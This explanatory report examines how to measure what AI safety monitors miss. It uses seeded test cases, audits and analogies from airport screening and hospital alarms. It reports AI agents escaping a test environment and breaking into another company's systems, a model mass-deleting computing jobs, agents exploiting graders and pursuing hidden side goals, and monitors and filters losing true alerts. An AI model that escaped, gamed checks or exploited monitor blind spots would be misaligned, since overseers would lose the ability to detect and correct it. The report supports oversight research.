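For an overseer with too many alerts to read, grades are more useful than a better estimate of the monitor's overall accuracy. They are also less sensitive to changes in the base rate. If only 10 of the 100,000 transcripts were bad instead of 100, about 6.5% of the alarms would be right instead of 41%, and about 0.2% of the warnings instead of 2%. The stated percentages would be far too high, but alarms would still be worth reading before warnings.

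These designs help much less when the monitor raises no alert, because checking alerts doesn't reveal misses. To measure misses, a developer needs real problems that the monitor failed to flag, or test cases made for the purpose. Grading the cases without alerts, as Zhou did with "Possible safe", could help an overseer choose which unflagged transcripts to read, but those grades would also be guesses until someone tested them on known misses.

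## Seeded test cases and audits in working systems

To find out what a monitor misses, an organisation can run an audit in which someone reads a sample of the cases that raised no alert. It can also seed the monitor's input by placing test cases with known answers among the real ones. Airports seed X-ray images to test their staff, industrial plants trigger their safety systems on purpose, and hospital researchers have audited alarms.

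### What audits and seeded cases can establish

Suppose the overseer in the transcript example reads 1,000 of the 98,911 silent transcripts, chosen at random. Ten of the silent transcripts contain misbehaviour, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 1,000/98,911)¹⁰ ≈ 10%.

The overseer would learn little from finding no misses in a sample of 1,000. Even if 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts were bad, a sample that size would contain none of them about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard, finding none is compatible with up to about 300 misses. The overseer would have to read about 25,600 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten misses.

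Seeding needs far fewer cases. If a developer gives the monitor 100 transcripts with known misbehaviour and it catches 90, its hit rate on such cases is probably between 82% and 95%. If an overseer has also investigated every alert and found 90 real cases, the monitor probably missed about 5 to 20 others, ignoring chance variation in the real cases.

| Check | Result | Misses compatible with it | Hit rate compatible with it |
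|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of 1,000 silent transcripts | No misses found | 0 to about 300 | 23% to 100% |
| 100 seeded cases | 90 caught | About 5 to 20 | 82% to 95% |

The seeded result applies to real cases only if they resemble the seeded ones. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the kind of misbehaviour the developer seeded but 10% of another kind, and the 100 real cases are split equally between the two. It will catch 50 and miss 50. An overseer who trusted the seeded result would assume the 50 catches were 90% of the total and estimate about 6 misses. A random audit avoids this error because it can find any kind of misbehaviour, including kinds nobody thought to seed.

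The overseer could also read the 1,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest suspicion scores. Under the bell-curve assumption behind d′, these would contain about four of the ten misses, while a random sample of the same size would contain 0.1 on average. But this method will not find misbehaviour that received a very low suspicion score.

### How airports test their screeners

Airport screeners look for bombs, guns and knives in X-ray images of baggage. Real threats are so rare that ordinary screening gives almost no feedback on whether screeners can find them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item to the image of a passenger's bag.

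*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport that projected threat items into the images of 2.9% of bags. When screeners suspect a prohibited item, they press a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, they examine the image again without it, since the bag could also contain a real threat. Otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives.

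The score is the screener's hit rate, the share of projected items that the screener finds. It does not measure the X-ray machine or the screener's opinion of the machine. The machines in this study had no automatic explosive detection for screeners to trust or distrust. In effect, the screener acts as the monitor, and the airport is the operator trying to find out how good the monitor is.

The system could not measure false alarms, because it recorded only the total number of bags that screeners rejected. Screeners were right to reject many of those bags, which contained things like oversized liquids.

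The data covered about 1.2 million projected items and 728 screeners. Buser and colleagues calculated the scores' reliability, which here means the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. If a certain number of tests gives a reliability of r, then k times as many tests should give

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The airport's results followed this formula closely. About 100 projected items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Doubling that to 200 would give 0.82 by the formula. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect a screener, such as compulsory retraining. As the average hit rate rose towards 90%, screeners' scores became more alike, and it took more tests to tell them apart.

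Buser and colleagues checked whether the scores predicted performance on real objects by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to smuggle prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners passed 79% of the tests. When a screener's projection score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing were about 1.5 times as high, which corresponds to a rise in the pass rate from 79% to about 85%. Screeners found a larger share of projected items than of smuggled ones, so the score is better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

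Feedback from these tests can also create a false sense of safety. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once they learn that no image was projected, even though that is the only case in which the suspicious object could be real. They recommend frequent covert tests so that screeners continue to expect real threats.

Regular seeding can also reveal when detection gets worse. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes field data in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. The drop was only 2% at first, but it then accelerated.

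### When people can recognise a test

Projected images don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged that 24% had visible faults, such as an object that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag, and that 26% showed an implausible situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. About a third of the images had at least one of these problems. The rate was 65% when the system projected the item onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% when it projected the item onto a bag.

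Screeners at this airport found 88% of projected items. If they found every item in the unrealistic third of images, they would have needed to find only 82% of the rest to reach that score. This hypothetical calculation shows how a fairly small share of obvious tests could explain a gap like the one between projected items and covert tests.

People can also learn to recognise test images they have seen before. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images each year, and hit rates still rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled or more familiar with the images, but the data can't show which. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a monitor and retests it on the same seeded cases would face the same uncertainty.

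Fixed targets give people a reason to care about the score itself. Under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate on projected items is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that screeners could start looking for signs of projection instead of prohibited items.

Seeding also fails if nobody collects the results properly. In 2016 the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that some airports had not reported required data on how well their screeners identified prohibited items. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for US airport screening, had also concluded after independent testing that the pass rates from one of its covert-test programmes were unreliable. According to a later GAO update, the TSA then introduced monthly reports that identify airports with missing projection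 data.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the first experiment on this effect, in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%. The miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

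The effect also appears outside short laboratory sessions. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) linked the rarity of cancer in breast screening to the cancers that radiologists miss.

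*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases in the evidence people demanded, so the average increase may be somewhat overestimated.

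When targets are rare, a higher threshold increases misses but can reduce total mistakes. Suppose someone misses 7% of targets and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless images. If they raise their threshold until they miss 30% of targets, and their d′ stays the same, their false-alarm rate falls to about 1.3%. With targets in 1% of images, they make fewer than 2 mistakes per 100 images instead of about 10.

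Feedback after every case made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that people were right to report nothing, which encourages them to do so again. Summaries after each block of cases had no detectable effect, but that evidence came from a single publication. Most of these comparisons were between different experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

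Without feedback, rarity sometimes has the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people began to count more borderline cases as targets when clear ones became rare. In realistic search tasks, such as spotting road hazards, withholding feedback removed people's extra reluctance to report targets but did not reliably make them more willing than usual to report them. An operator who learns the truth about every ordinary case could therefore become less willing to report problems than one who learns nothing. Experiments with equal numbers of faulty and good products could not reveal this disadvantage of outcome feedback.

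### Whether seeded cases restore detection

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection of rare targets increased only when they inserted bursts of trials with common targets and feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if people had lowered their threshold for reporting a target. Caruso and colleagues think people formed an idea during the bursts of how common targets were and kept it afterwards.

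Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested bursts again, along with a method closer to threat image projection. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays, and students received no feedback on these. Some students also saw a burst of 50 extra displays with feedback, half containing a T. The others saw 50 extra displays, all with a T and feedback, scattered among the ordinary ones. Both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed near or below 2%.

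The benefit depended on what the researchers seeded. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other one. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain why. Students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often in the extra displays, but they did not inspect more shapes overall.

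A fourth experiment, with 81 students, tested whether feedback was necessary. One letter appeared in 80% of the extra displays, and students' detection of it in ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. This improvement did not differ detectably between students with and without feedback on the extra displays. Becker and colleagues conclude that seeded targets help mainly by making targets seem more common. Students with feedback found more targets overall, but their advantage was not detectably larger in the block with extra displays, so it may partly reflect differences between the groups.

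These experiments measured how well people search, not what they believe about a machine. If the results carry over to transcripts, seeding transcripts with many cases of deleted files would make overseers better at spotting deleted files but might not help them detect subtle deception.

Field evidence that seeding improves detection is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was better at airports that had adopted threat image projection than at those that had not, but the airports may have differed in other ways. Seeding also takes staff time that could be used for other things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

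### How seeding changes the apparent base rate

Seeded cases can mislead operators about how often alerts are right. Suppose 2.9% of the 100,000 transcripts contained seeded misbehaviour, the same rate as at the airport, and the monitor caught 90% of it. About 73% of all alerts would then be right, instead of 8%. An overseer who never learned which cases were seeded might reasonably start suspending agents without reading the transcripts, even though most alerts on unseeded transcripts would still be false.

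Telling the overseer immediately after each seeded case that it was seeded, as airports do, allows real alerts to be counted separately. This does not necessarily remove the detection benefit of seeding. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, feedback appeared only on the extra displays, so students could tell afterwards which displays were extra, and they still found more targets in the other displays.

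Some researchers have changed people's expectations with false feedback instead. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told people they had missed targets in some images that contained none. This made people more willing to report targets and improved detection. In another experiment, which used mammograms, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too willing to report cancer. False feedback may be useful for studying search, but it would give operators wrong beliefs about both the problem and their own performance.

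### Triggering safety systems on purpose

A chemical plant's emergency shutdown system may go years without having to act, and during that time a broken one looks the same as a working one. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes failures that may shut the plant down unnecessarily from dangerous failures that may stop the system from working when needed. Automatic self-checks reveal some dangerous failures. To find the rest, engineers run proof tests, in which they deliberately trigger all or part of the system.

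HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example* gives a simplified formula for systems that rarely have to act:

average chance of failure when needed = dangerous failure rate × time between tests / 2.

The formula divides by two because a failure occurs, on average, halfway between two tests and stays hidden until the next one. If a system fails dangerously once every 50 years on average, yearly tests keep the average chance of failure at 1%, and tests every five years keep it at 5%.

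This calculation assumes that a test finds every hidden failure. In an example from Valve Magazine's *Are your safety instrumented systems proof tests effective*, self-checks miss 90 of every 100 dangerous failures and the proof test finds 72 of those 90, or 80%. If the yearly test in the previous example also found only 80% of failures, and the rest stayed hidden until engineers replaced the system after ten years, the average chance of failure would be 2.8% instead of 1%. Monthly testing would reduce it only to about 2.1%, because more frequent tests would still miss the same failures. Adding more seeded cases of a familiar kind has the same limitation.

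Proof tests measure the machine and are particularly good at detecting complete failure. A few seeded cases can do the same for an AI monitor. A monitor with a 90% hit rate would miss three independent seeded cases in a row only one time in a thousand. Anthropic's biological-content filter was off for eleven months, and one seeded case a day would probably have revealed the fault within days.

Where someone inserts a test case determines what it tests. A bad transcript tests the whole process if it enters at the monitor's input and has to reach a human reader. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of such cases, a filter passes on half of the resulting alerts, and the reader recognises 80% of those. The whole process then catches 36%, while testing only the monitor would give a figure of 90%.

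### Auditing alarms in hospitals

Nurses can often check an alarm by looking at the patient, but they have many to check. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research finding that 86% to 99.5% of patient monitor alarms were false, and that intensive care nurses had to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Together, these ranges could mean anywhere from fewer than one to more than 50 true alarms per patient per day.

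*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 42% of alarms, meaning that they checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. They silenced, ignored or switched off the others without investigating, or responded late. The share of effective responses rose from 39% to 47% after the hospital introduced a manual on handling alarms.

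If those nurses' alarms were as unreliable as the ones in the earlier research, the nurses followed up many more alarms than were true. However, the figures come from different studies, and a false alarm may still have a cause that needs attention, such as a loose sensor. Researchers also can't tell from the response rate how many of the 58% of alarms that nurses handled badly were true. To find out, they would need to judge whether each alarm was true and record what the nurse did about it.

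In a survey reported in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, almost all of 24 nurses agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead staff to disable alarms. The survey recorded what nurses believe about alarms in general, but it did not measure how often their own monitors were right or how often they switched them off.

An audit can test such beliefs, though the results may be harder to interpret than they seem. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* used cameras in a neonatal intensive care unit where nurses thought infants set off more alarms while receiving care. A nurse was in the room for 35% of critical alarms, which the study takes as support for that belief. But if nurses also spent 35% of their time in the room, alarms would be no more common during care than at other times. Audits like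 this can also be expensive. Earlier research put the price of collecting and analysing video at over $300 an hour, though this study reduced it by taking a picture every five seconds.

Auditors also make mistakes, and when real problems are rare, even a few false positives can ruin an estimate. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 random silent transcripts and mistakenly judges 1% of the harmless ones harmful. The reviewer will report about ten misses, although the sample probably contains none. Applied to all the silent transcripts, that result implies about 990 misses and a hit rate of 8% instead of 90%. A second reviewer who rechecked those ten and made independent errors at the same rate would usually clear all of them.

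Seeded cases avoid some of this uncertainty because the people who write them know what they contain. Those people can still be wrong about whether a case deserves an alert. If 5 of the 100 seeded transcripts were actually harmless, a monitor that correctly ignored those 5 and caught 90% of the other 95 would score about 86%, and its developer might lower the threshold to fix a fault the monitor didn't have.

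## What overseers of AI safety monitors know about their reliability

In 2026, people who oversee an AI monitor can usually learn how it performed on its developer's test cases and how its investigated alerts turned out. They know much less about the cases that raised no alert. Anthropic's monitoring of its own coding agents is a good example because the company has published results for several stages of the process, many of them in an April 2026 risk update about its model Claude Mythos Preview.

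### Test results from a working monitor

One monitor in the April update reads both the agent's output and the prompts that led to it. The first version of this monitor gave its verdicts directly, and a later version reasoned in writing before each one. The table shows the share of cases each version flagged. SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench are tests in which an agent pursues a hidden side goal while doing an ordinary task.

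| Cases | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena attempts, agent with extended reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, side goals that Mythos Preview achieved (69 cases) | 70% | 93% |
| Transcripts that people made for an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Internal transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
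| The most effective attack by an outside tester | About 0% | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The hit rates in these results range from about 0% to 100%, and which one applies depends on what real misbehaviour looks like, so an overseer can't take a single figure from them. The internal transcripts are probably the closest to real misbehaviour, but there are only seven, and catching five of them is compatible with a hit rate anywhere between 29% and 96%. Anthropic's best guess is that the hit rate on individual transcripts is high for most kinds of misalignment a coding agent might show, except deliberate underperformance.

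Anthropic also tested the filter between this monitor and the researchers by putting the five transcripts from the internal exercise into a day of real traffic. Four got through, but with so few cases, the true pass rate could be as low as 28%. The company had not run a similar test on the filter for its other main monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without checking how many true alerts they lost. By August, the filtering stage was losing most of the true alerts in two of the company's evaluations. The tests were different, so this does not prove that the filter got worse, but an overseer who still relied on "four out of five" would have been too confident.

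The April update also describes two real misses, in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers, probably because the filter focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. The process did bring several of the most serious known incidents to their attention, along with some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. These catches show that the monitor is useful, but not what share of the misbehaviour it finds.

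Anthropic has looked for misses more directly in the monitors it uses during training and in the AI graders that score its behavioural tests. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that did not depend on the monitors' scores. They did not find many important misses. Anthropic did not report how many transcripts they read or how many misses they found, so it is hard to say how reassuring this is. In the earlier audit example, finding no misses in 1,000 random transcripts still left the possibility of up to about 300 misses among the unread ones.

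### Coverage and repeated misbehaviour

A monitor's hit rate applies only to the traffic it reads. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating all happened in one kind of traffic, and the monitor read 0.2% of that traffic. A monitor that catches 90% of the misbehaviour it reads would catch about one in 560 one-step incidents there. Longer incidents are easier to catch. If the sampling is random, the monitor has about an even chance of reading at least one step of a 350-step incident, though that step may look harmless.

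Repetition also makes detection more likely. If the whole process catches half of all incidents and its misses are independent, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of catching at least one of five. Anthropic reasons similarly in its risk update, arguing that a model that misbehaved at all would probably do so more than once, so monitoring would probably produce some evidence.

The calculation behind this assumes that a model has many opportunities to misbehave and does so on each with the same small probability. The chance of exactly one incident is then at most about 37%. Anthropic concludes that either no incidents or at least two is more likely, with a chance of at least about 63%.

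But most of that 63% is models that never misbehave. The chance of two or more incidents is only 26%. Among models that misbehave, about 58% would do so exactly once, so this calculation does not support the claim that repetition is likely. For these models, repetition becomes more likely than not only when the expected number of incidents is above about 1.3. Anthropic adds that a model would be unlikely to hit the critical probability exactly, but at a lower probability, a model that misbehaved would be even more likely to do so only once. Repeated incidents may also resemble each other, in which case a monitor that missed the first would probably miss the others.

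### Where the right answers come from

To publish a monitor's error rate, a developer needs to know the right answers, and these often come from another monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic uses to find harmful requests from users. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review it, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

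On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates measure agreement with the classifier, so they could differ a lot from the true hit rate. Suppose the classifier performed like the monitor in the transcript example, with 90 true and 999 false alerts. A second monitor could repeat 78% of those 1,089 alerts (849) whether it caught all 90 true ones or none of them. A good classifier would make such a large gap between agreement and the true hit rate much less possible, but neither the 78% nor the 94% would account for harmful conversations that both systems missed.

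Judging a monitor by its agreement with a classifier can also make it look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify. If they counted false positives against the classifier's verdicts, any misuse in the test that self-assessment caught and the classifier missed would have counted as a false positive.

Operators can estimate how much a monitor misses by running it on examples that people have found by hand. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, did this with a monitor it used to look for cheating by AI models in its tests. It told readers to treat the monitor's counts as lower bounds. This was sensible, because people probably found the more obvious examples, and the monitor may do worse on the others. But a count of alerts is a lower bound only if nearly all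 the alerts are correct. UK AISI had revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives.

Developers may also test a monitor on a known incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report as stating that the monitor OpenAI now uses, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If OpenAI is right, the monitor can catch at least one serious incident, but one catch in one attempt is compatible with a hit rate as low as 2.5%, even if the incident was typical.

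### How much monitors differ on the same test

Monitors can be compared by testing them on the same set of cases. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour by AI models with a harmless response to the same kind of task. In some examples, the model broke safety rules or permissions, for instance by including insecure code. In others, a hint in the prompt led the model to a wrong answer, or the model exploited a flaw in how its work would be graded.

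The researchers tried 22 language models as monitors. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and false-alarm rates varied about as widely. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (r = −0.54). Different thresholds for raising an alarm would produce this pattern, but the correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation, so the models also differed in how well they could tell misbehaviour from harmless work. Many were worse than some other model on both measures. Most of the 22 were inexpensive models that newer ones have overtaken, so the results are more useful for showing how much the choice of monitor matters than for estimating what a current monitor would miss.

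Error rates also depended on the monitors' instructions. When the researchers required monitors to quote evidence for each alert, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms about them. The requirement made little difference for answers that a hint had distorted, perhaps because there was often no single passage to quote.

These rates may not hold for real transcripts. The exploited grading cases include only examples that two experts agreed on, which leaves out ambiguous ones. Some of the safety examples came from people's choices between two responses, and the response they liked less was not necessarily harmful. Half of all the cases were bad, so a much larger share of a monitor's alerts would be correct on this test than on real transcripts.

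Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to be a better monitor. After training on insecure code, it missed none of the insecure code in the test, compared with 59% before, and its false-alarm rate was only 3%. But it missed 86% of the coding cases in which a model had exploited the grading, up from 49% before training. Training on all the data also raised this miss rate, to 70%. An overseer who heard only about the insecure code results would think the monitor had become almost perfect.

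### What a cap on false alarms guarantees

Some statistical methods go further than reporting a false-alarm rate and guarantee a limit on it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested two simple ones. A separate model scores an output for safety as the monitored model writes it, and the monitor raises an alert the first time the score falls below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the developer needs a set of outputs that people know to be harmless. The less demanding method uses the highest threshold for which

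(false alarms among the known cases + 1) / (number of known cases + 1) ≤ chosen limit.

With 999 harmless transcripts and a 1% limit on the false alarm rate, the threshold may produce at most nine false alarms on those transcripts. A 1% limit requires at least 99 transcripts, and with exactly 99, none may raise an alert. This guarantee holds on average over the sets of harmless transcripts a developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set could still lead to a higher rate. The stricter method limits the chance of this but needs more data. For 95% confidence in a 1% limit, it needs at least 299 harmless transcripts with no false alarms.

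When misbehaviour is rare, harmless cases are easy to find. A developer could set the alert threshold using 999 random transcripts without reading them. On average, about one would be bad, and counting an alert on it as a false alarm would only make the threshold a little stricter than necessary.

The same approach can cap the miss rate if the known cases are bad transcripts. Nine are enough in principle for a 10% limit, but only if the monitor catches them all. With 100, it could miss nine. Collecting 100 real cases at a base rate of 0.1% would require identifying every bad transcript among about 100,000. Seeded cases are easier to obtain, but the guarantee holds only if the known cases come from the same source as the ones the monitor will later see. A threshold set on synthetic misbehaviour therefore caps misses only for misbehaviour of that kind.

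A limit on false alarms doesn't ensure that a monitor detects anything, since a monitor that flagged a random 1% of transcripts would satisfy a 1% limit. In the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, the two simple methods kept false alarms within their limits on all the data, but detection depended on the quality of the scores. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one data set, for which the scoring model was specially trained, and fewer than 80% in another. On mathematical problems, a purpose-built scoring model let the monitors catch over 90% of wrong solutions at a false-alarm limit of about 30%. With a score that took less compute, based on the model's confidence in its own words, they caught about half.

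Overseers also need to know whether a monitor's false alarm rate applies to whole outputs or to single steps. Schirmer and colleagues cap the share of harmless outputs that raise an alert at any point. A 1% limit for each step would be much weaker because, if errors were independent, 63% of harmless 100-step transcripts would raise at least one alert.

### Why a measured figure goes out of date

Error rates apply to a particular monitor reading the work of a particular system, and developers keep changing both. When Anthropic let its monitor reason in writing, the share of internal traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%, though the traffic may have changed as well. If 0.1% of transcripts were bad both before and after the change, and the hit rates from the synthetic test applied, the share of alerts that were correct would have fallen from about 31% to 10%. The new version would still have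 caught more bad transcripts, but an overseer who judged it by how many of its alerts were correct would have thought it had become worse.

A change in the monitored model can be harder to notice because the monitor stays the same. Many monitors depend on what the agent writes about its plans. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a developer measured a monitor's hit rate on an older model that wrote out more of its reasoning, that rate may therefore be too high for the newer model. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

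Lindsey's team at Anthropic is responding with monitors that examine a model's internal activity instead of its words. Anthropic already uses them in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This helps an overseer decide how much weight to give the monitors, but it does not provide an error rate.

The base rate of misbehaviour can also change when a developer extends a monitor to new kinds of work, and the share of alerts that are right changes with it. In August 2026, after that summer's incidents, Anthropic expanded its offline monitoring beyond coding work to most other internal use of its frontier agents. If misbehaviour was more common in the newly monitored work, a larger share of alerts would be right, and overseers who relied on the old figures would be too sceptical of new alerts.

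### AI overseers that reject correct work

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models' work, and such an overseer's error rates can depend on how the work is presented. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 19 tasks in which they had to accept or reject an assistant's restaurant recommendation. Each restaurant had to meet several criteria, such as being cheap and having good service. The recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, the overseer always had a customer review that revealed the problem.

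The researchers analysed 4,551 judgements, varying only how much the assistant wrote about its checks, from nothing to a step-by-step account, and whether each review carried the name of its restaurant. A confident account made some of the overseers too suspicious, although the researchers were testing whether it would make them too trusting. The overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations however much the assistant had written. But the most affected of the five models rejected 58% of correct recommendations when there was no account and 96% when the account was most detailed. Across all five models, each step towards more detail raised the odds of a wrong rejection by about 44%.

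Adding the restaurants' names to the reviews greatly reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Without the names, it was often unclear which restaurant a complaint was about, and the models' outputs gave this as the reason for about 60% of the wrong rejections. Most of the improvement was in three models with downloadable weights, while results for two of Anthropic's models hardly changed.

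These results concern language models, and people might react differently to the same accounts. The overseers also always had the decisive evidence in front of them, so the experiment does not show how well they would detect hidden problems. It does show that a monitor's figures can also go out of date when the agent changes and the monitor does not. If an update made an agent describe its work in more detail, and this raised the odds of a false alarm by 44%, the monitor in the transcript example would raise about 1,430 false alerts instead of 999.

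### What is known about the people who review alerts

Accounts of how people treat alerts from AI monitors are rare and contain few numbers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reviewers who checked training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by earning rewards. Monitors flagged environments that were broken or that allowed a model to cheat, and the reviewers decided whether each alert was right. They sometimes dismissed correct alerts as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

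A low base rate of problems does not explain this as easily as it might explain careless approval of coding agents' commands. In April, Anthropic paused changes to its environments and examined the environments. It flagged more than 10% for problems and restored those only after staff had fixed them. Workload may have mattered more, since problems were arriving faster than people could handle them. The reviewers may also have seen many false alerts, as the company says it wants to make its detection more precise. Anthropic did not report how many alerts the reviewers dismissed, how many of the dismissed alerts were correct, or what the reviewers thought of the monitor.

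When reviewers wrongly dismiss alerts, the records also understate how accurate the monitor's alerts were. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing an alert, which could prevent such mistakes whether or not reviewers come to trust the monitor more.

Interviews have so far addressed broader questions. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities to assess how AI oversight works and how it is likely to change. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, so reviewers are unlikely to have learned them from experts.

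None of these sources measures how reliable reviewers think their monitor is. Researchers would have to ask reviewers what share of alerts they think are right and what share of misbehaviour they think the monitor misses, then compare the answers with results from seeded cases and audits. Without that comparison, it is unknown whether reviewers at AI companies trust their monitors too much, too little or about the right amount.

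### What EU law requires people to be told

The European Union's AI Act gives a right to information to overseers of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is, how that accuracy was measured, and what foreseeable circumstances could change it. They must also design the system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

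The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these uses. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to move it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that existing EU safety law covers.

These rules would only partly help an overseer. The Act does not require separate hit and false-alarm rates for a system that raises alerts, and a monitor that never raises an alert can still have high overall accuracy. The Act also does not require anyone to tell overseers how individual cases turned out. Its duty on automation bias covers only overreliance, although people in several of the experiments relied too little on an aid that performed better than they did.

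Many overseers of AI safety monitors will probably fall outside these rules. Monitoring a company's own coding agents is not in itself one of the uses on the Act's high-risk list. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must disclose that system's accuracy. But a separate monitor that watches the system for misbehaviour would need the same disclosure only if it counted as part of the high-risk system or as a high-risk system itself.
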